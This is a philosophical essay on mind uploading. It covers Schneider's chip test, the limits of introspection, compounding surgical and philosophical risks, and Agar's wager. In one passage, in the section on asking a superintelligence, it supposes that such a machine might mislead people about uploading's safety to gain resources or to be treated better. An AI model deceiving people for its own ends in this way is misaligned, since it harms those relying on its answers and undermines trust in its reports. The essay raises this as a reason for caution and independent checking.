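Susan Schneider, who argued alongside Corabi that uploading wouldn't preserve a person, has proposed a test for consciousness that relies on the patient's own experience. In her chip test, doctors temporarily suppress activity in a small part of someone's brain and have a silicon chip take over its function. If the patient notices that part of their experience is missing, they tell the doctors, who stop. If the doctors replace the whole brain in this way and the patient never notices a loss, Schneider would take this as good evidence that the chips support consciousness.

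The test resembles Chalmers's thought experiment, except that Chalmers stipulates that each chip does exactly what its neuron did, which guarantees that the patient will report no change. Schneider thinks that real chips will inevitably differ from neurons at a fine enough scale, so the patient might report a change. It would take a long run of failures to show that silicon was unsuitable, since a single failure might be the engineers' mistake. She sets aside chips designed to fool the rest of the brain, which she thinks would be difficult to make.

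*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) argues that Schneider's chip test has an "audience problem" because it can't persuade the people who need it. Those people distrust a brain made wholly of chips when it claims to be conscious, and they have no obvious reason to trust the same claim from a very similar brain that is 99 per cent chips. Anyone who does trust the fully replaced brain doesn't need the test.

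Schneider thinks replacing one small part of the brain wouldn't destroy a patient's consciousness or intelligence, so if the replacement is done in small steps, the patient should be able to notice any loss as it happens. This would be a good reply if the loss were sure to come early, while most of the brain was still alive. Udell and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume that, and point out that a gradual change may be easier to miss.

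A deliberately simple model of how people examine their own minds illustrates why it is hard to tell whether uploading has worked. In the model, part of the brain sends queries to other regions and judges from the replies what the person is experiencing. If doctors put a chip in place of a region that normally produces the feeling of thirst, a good chip will reply to the query as the living region would have. The patient will then sincerely report feeling thirsty, whether or not any feeling of thirst remains.

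The test would be inconclusive even if, as some philosophers hold, people can't be wrong when they truly introspect, because the experience is itself part of the judgement. The patient might not be introspecting at all, but only going through a process that produces the same words.

Agar reached a similar conclusion by imagining an implant that does arithmetic. A patient who works out five times five by adding fives is aware of 10, 15 and 20, and then of the answer. They would be aware of the same numbers if the implant calculated without consciousness and sent each result to the living part of the brain. Agar compared gradual replacement with Alzheimer's disease, in which patients often discover what they have lost when they fail at something they used to do easily. A patient with good implants would never fail, so they might never discover a loss.

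Switching the living tissue back on wouldn't solve this problem. The patient would have a wholly biological brain again and might clearly remember feeling thirsty during the test. But the brain would have formed that memory from the chip's signals, and it would have formed the same memory even if the chip had produced no feeling.

The chip test is still useful for finding bad chips. If a patient says half their visual field has vanished, the doctors should believe them and stop the procedure. Udell and Schwitzgebel think the test could also help people who believe that consciousness depends on the brain's intermediate organisation. A copy made in one step might behave correctly through quite different internal processes. Gradual replacement might reveal the difference, because each chip has to work with the tissue around it.

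Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed another test, for AI systems rather than patients. The testers keep an AI from learning what people say about consciousness, then see whether it easily understands ideas such as life after death or two people swapping bodies. An upload couldn't take this test because it would remember a lifetime of hearing people talk about these ideas. Emulating a newborn and raising it in isolation would be cruel, and it wouldn't help either. A faithful emulation would come up with the same ideas as a biological child, whether or not it was conscious.

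### Asking a superintelligence

If uploading followed an intelligence explosion, people could ask a superintelligence whether it had worked, though even a superintelligence might not be able to tell. Agar allows that a mind with the universe's computing power might solve every philosophical problem, but people would have to decide about uploading long before such a mind existed, perhaps with only modest improvements to their own intelligence. Much better instruments haven't settled the question of consciousness, and Agar notes that philosophers still take ancient Greek ideas about the mind seriously, even though Greek physics and biology are now mostly of historical interest.

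The ability to design AI might not bring philosophical insight with it, which would be another of Chalmers's correlation obstacles. A designer can test a machine by building it and seeing whether it works, but nobody can test a theory of consciousness on an upload that way.

The philosopher Frank Jackson described a scientist, Mary, who has lived in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision but doesn't know what it is like to see red. Chalmers uses this example to suggest that complete physical knowledge of a system leaves some questions about its experience open. If he is right, a superintelligence could know everything about an upload's circuits and still be unable to deduce whether the upload was conscious.

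A superintelligence might find a theory that predicted, better than any current one, which events in a living brain people experience. Scientists could test those predictions on human volunteers. But applying the theory to silicon would mean extending it beyond the cases scientists had tested, as supporters of integrated information theory already do with theirs.

People would also need a reason to believe the machine's answer. Mathematicians can check proofs they could never have found. Philosophical arguments are harder to check, because they usually depend on a premise that some people find obvious and others don't, such as that nobody could be as wrong about their own experience as Joe. A superintelligence with an excellent record in physics would have no record on this question, because there are no uploads whose consciousness we already know about. Agreement among several AI systems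 would be weak evidence if they had all learned from the same human writings.

The machine's motives would also matter. A machine that wanted the resources people use might tell them uploading was safe. A kinder one might say the same to comfort the dying. If the machine was a program, it might also have an interest in persuading people that programs can be conscious, since people would then treat it better.

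The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects nonbiological minds to be intelligent enough to convince people that they are conscious. Agar replies that their success in convincing people would not show that they are conscious, just as a lender's success in persuading home buyers that they can afford a mortgage does not show that they can. People's belief that a machine is conscious is weaker evidence the better the machine is at persuading them.

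Schneider writes in *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* that AI development will go ahead whether or not experts agree on what makes a machine conscious. The same may be true of uploading, and most people would then make up their minds by looking at those who had already done it.

### If everyone came to believe it

Chalmers expects familiarity to remove most people's doubts about whether uploads are conscious and whether people survive uploading. He thinks that once partial uploads were common and behaved normally, doubting that they were conscious would come to seem like believing that people of another ethnicity or gender are zombies. Most people would then accept full uploads too.

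The IEET article cites cochlear implants as a present-day example, but like an artificial eye, they leave the patient's brain alive. The comparison with ethnicity has a similar weakness. People of all ethnicities have living human brains, but an upload does not, and biological theorists think that difference is important.

Even if most people believed that uploads were conscious and that people survived uploading, their belief would be poor evidence of either. Uploads that felt nothing would tell the same jokes and recount the same memories as conscious ones.

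Attitudes to uploading also depend on things that have no bearing on whether it works. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that existential meaning and beliefs about an afterlife predict whether people approve of it. The participants read a story in which tiny robots replace a researcher's neurons one by one, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. Because the story says he wakes up, we can learn little from their approval about whether they think he really would.

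### How small risks add up

Even if the philosophers on the optimistic side are right, an upload could fail because of ordinary mistakes. Suppose surgeons replace Dave's brain in 100 steps, and each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious fault that nobody detects. The chance of at least one such fault is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If each of a hundred operations has a 0.01 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 per cent. So a success rate that seems excellent for one operation may be much too low for a hundred.

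Better checking can reduce the risk even if the chips don't improve. Suppose that 5 per cent of replacements have a serious fault and the clinic's check misses one fault in five, which gives the 1 per cent above. A second independent check that also misses one in five lowers the rate of undetected faults to 0.2 per cent a step and the total risk to 18 per cent. With four such checks in all, the total risk is under 1 per cent. But the checks must be independent. If all four compare only electrical signals, they will all miss the same chemical fault.

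The faults may not be independent either. If the chip's design leaves out something important, every chip will have the same defect. If the chance of such a design error is 1 per cent, Dave's chance of any fault is 1 per cent instead of 63, but a fault would affect his entire brain. Scattered failures might be less serious, since people normally survive losing some neurons.

To claim a fault rate below 0.01 per cent, a clinic would also need about 30,000 faultless replacements, or 300 patients with 100 replacements each. This figure comes from the rule of thumb that if nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The clinic would also have to examine those patients thoroughly enough to find any faults that its ordinary checks missed.

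Doubts about philosophy also compound. Dave benefits from being uploaded only if the copy is faithful, the hardware is of a suitable kind, the upload is conscious, it continues Dave, and its operator keeps running it properly. If each condition is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. For that probability to reach 90 per cent, each condition would have to be about 98 per cent likely.

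This kind of calculation can mislead in the other direction. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), a blog post on Agar's argument, warns that joining enough uncertain claims together can make almost anything look improbable. Estimating the probability of each condition given the ones before it guards against this. If a faithful copy on suitable hardware is bound to be conscious, the third condition adds no further doubt, and the combined probability is 41 per cent.

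### Agar's wager

Whether a patient should accept odds like these depends on the patient's alternatives. Agar argues that most people should refuse. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument that believing in God is prudent even if you doubt that he exists.

Searle imagined himself in a room, answering questions written in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. He concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. If he is right, being uploaded is like dying, from the person's own point of view. The upload is conscious, lives longer and becomes far more intelligent if Kurzweil is right. Agar doesn't claim to know which of them is right, but he thinks even someone 80 per cent confident in Kurzweil's view should refuse to be uploaded, because they would be taking a 20 per cent chance of dying for rather little extra benefit.

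Let S be the value to Dave of life as a successful upload, B the value of carrying on without uploading, and p the probability that uploading succeeds. If death counts as zero, the expected value of uploading is p × S, so uploading has the higher expected value when p is greater than B/S. The values in the table are invented, with S set at 100.

| What Dave has if he refuses | B | Break-even probability |
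|---|---|---|
| A very long, healthy biological life | 90 | 90% |
| A long biological life worth half as much as an upload's | 50 | 50% |
| A few more decades | 10 | 10% |
| A few months of terminal illness | 0.5 | 0.5% |

So a 20 per cent doubt is enough to justify refusing only if biological life is worth more than 80 per cent as much as an upload's. Agar gives two reasons to think it would be. First, he thinks medicine will probably learn to extend life indefinitely before anyone can upload a brain, because he expects uploading to be harder. Second, an upload's enormous abilities might not be worth much to the person choosing. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, because the first million satisfies most of their wishes. He also fears that a vastly enhanced upload might stop caring about the person's children.

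The philosopher Neil Levy answered Agar in *Searle's Wager*. He understood Agar to be saying that any chance of death makes uploading irrational, and he objected that too many ordinary actions carry some chance of death for this rule to be useful. He also thought uploading was less likely to mean death than Agar supposed, but he didn't claim that uploading would be rational.

Agar replied in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?*, he conceded that the size of the risk matters but argued that it was still large enough. He says that when informed people with no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He asks whether you would take a bet in which you win a small sum if your main philosophical beliefs are true and die if they are false. He is fairly sure that physicalism is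 true but wouldn't bet his life on it.

The bet doesn't add much to his case. As the blog post points out, it is a more general form of the wager. It is also persuasive in large part because the prize is small. Hardly anyone would risk their life for a little money, even at very good odds, but a person considering uploading might gain a great deal more.

Levy also argued that Agar was judging the benefits from our point of view, and that people who already had long lives and enhanced bodies might see more in uploading than we do. Agar answered that people might lose their individuality, which they are likely to go on valuing, in Kurzweil's vision of intelligence filling the universe. That is a good reason to avoid Kurzweil's version of uploading, but it doesn't apply to someone who stays much the same after being uploaded.

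The strongest part of the wager, the comparison with a long biological life, works only if that life is available. Agar says that indefinite life extension need only be likely to arrive before uploading. But treatments that haven't been invented can't save a dying patient, however likely they once seemed. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for a terminally ill person. On the figures in the table, even the 33 per cent chance from the five conditions would be far more than such a patient needed.

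But the formula treats death as the worst result. In a LessWrong discussion with the same title as Agar's paper, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, someone passes on the writer Gwern's point that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies. Suppose a dying patient has a 33 per cent chance of a good life as an upload and a 1 per cent chance of being trapped in a terrible one. If the terrible life is 33 times as bad as the good life is good, the two cancel out, and uploading is no better than death. So even a dying patient has a reason to ask who will own the computer that runs the upload.

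Another commenter in the same discussion thinks it is confused to ask for the probability that you will "really go on". This is partly right if the deflationary view is true, because there is then no further fact about survival to be unsure about. Dave would instead have to decide how much each relation matters to him. He could still be unsure whether the upload would be conscious, which is the doubt Agar mainly relies on.

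### What reliable uploading would need

Testing cannot remove all these doubts, but a clinic could design an upload to satisfy as many of the competing theories as possible. The table lists the main conditions such an upload would have to meet and the position or problem behind each.

| Condition | Why a patient would need it | What anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Organisational invariance covers only copies with the brain's fine-grained organisation, and Cao doubts that chips can have it | Neural activity, responses to stimulation, memory and behaviour |
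| Suitable hardware | Integrated information theory and biological naturalism both make consciousness depend on it | The machine's physical structure, but not which theory is true |
| Continuity | Dainton's theory requires a lasting capacity for consciousness, and the narrow psychological theory a single continuing brain | Whether the replacement was gradual and the brain kept working |
| Reversibility | Surgeons may discover a fault only after several more replacements | Whether the original tissue still works when they restore it |
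| Independent checking | Small faults accumulate, and a clinic has reasons to overlook them | Whether different methods and different testers agree |
| Consent | On the deflationary view, patients may reasonably value different kinds of continuity | What the patient understood and agreed to beforehand |
| A trustworthy operator | An upload can't protect itself from whoever controls its hardware | The operator's record, legal duties and security |

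An upload also has to stay faithful to the original after the operation, and running it too fast might stop it being conscious. Agar points out that much of what the brain does very quickly, such as working out where a tennis ball is going, is unconscious, and he wonders whether thought above a certain speed can be conscious at all. This is speculation, but Chalmers's arguments don't rule it out, so a cautious patient would ask the operator to run the upload at human speed, at least at first.

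The IEET article favors a pause after each replacement of neurons so that the patient can check whether he is still himself. He would feel that he was whether or not it was true, so the pause couldn't settle that question. But it would give slow faults time to appear while he could still ask the surgeons to put the neurons back.

To keep the upload reversible, the surgeons would have to silence the old neurons but keep them alive. By the end, Dave would have a working silicon brain and a complete dormant biological one. If the surgeons then woke the old brain while the new one was still running, two people would claim to be Dave, and if they destroyed it, the upload could no longer be reversed. Dave would need to decide before the operation what the surgeons should do with the old brain, because afterwards the upload would be giving the instructions, and the upload might not be Dave.

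Consent would also have to cover questions no surgical patient faces, such as whether the operator may copy, alter, pause or switch off the upload. The upload should be able to refuse these things later, but if Dave never agreed to them, the upload's agreement can't make up for that.

The testers should not work for the clinic, and at least some of them should doubt that uploading works, since doubters would have the most reason to look for faults. If AI systems do the testing, they should not all come from the same developer or be copies of the system that designed the chips.

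A clinic that met every condition in the table would have nothing to offer a patient who believes that a person is a living animal and cares only about that animal's survival. Someone who believes that any faithful copy is enough could do without continuity and avoid a hundred operations.
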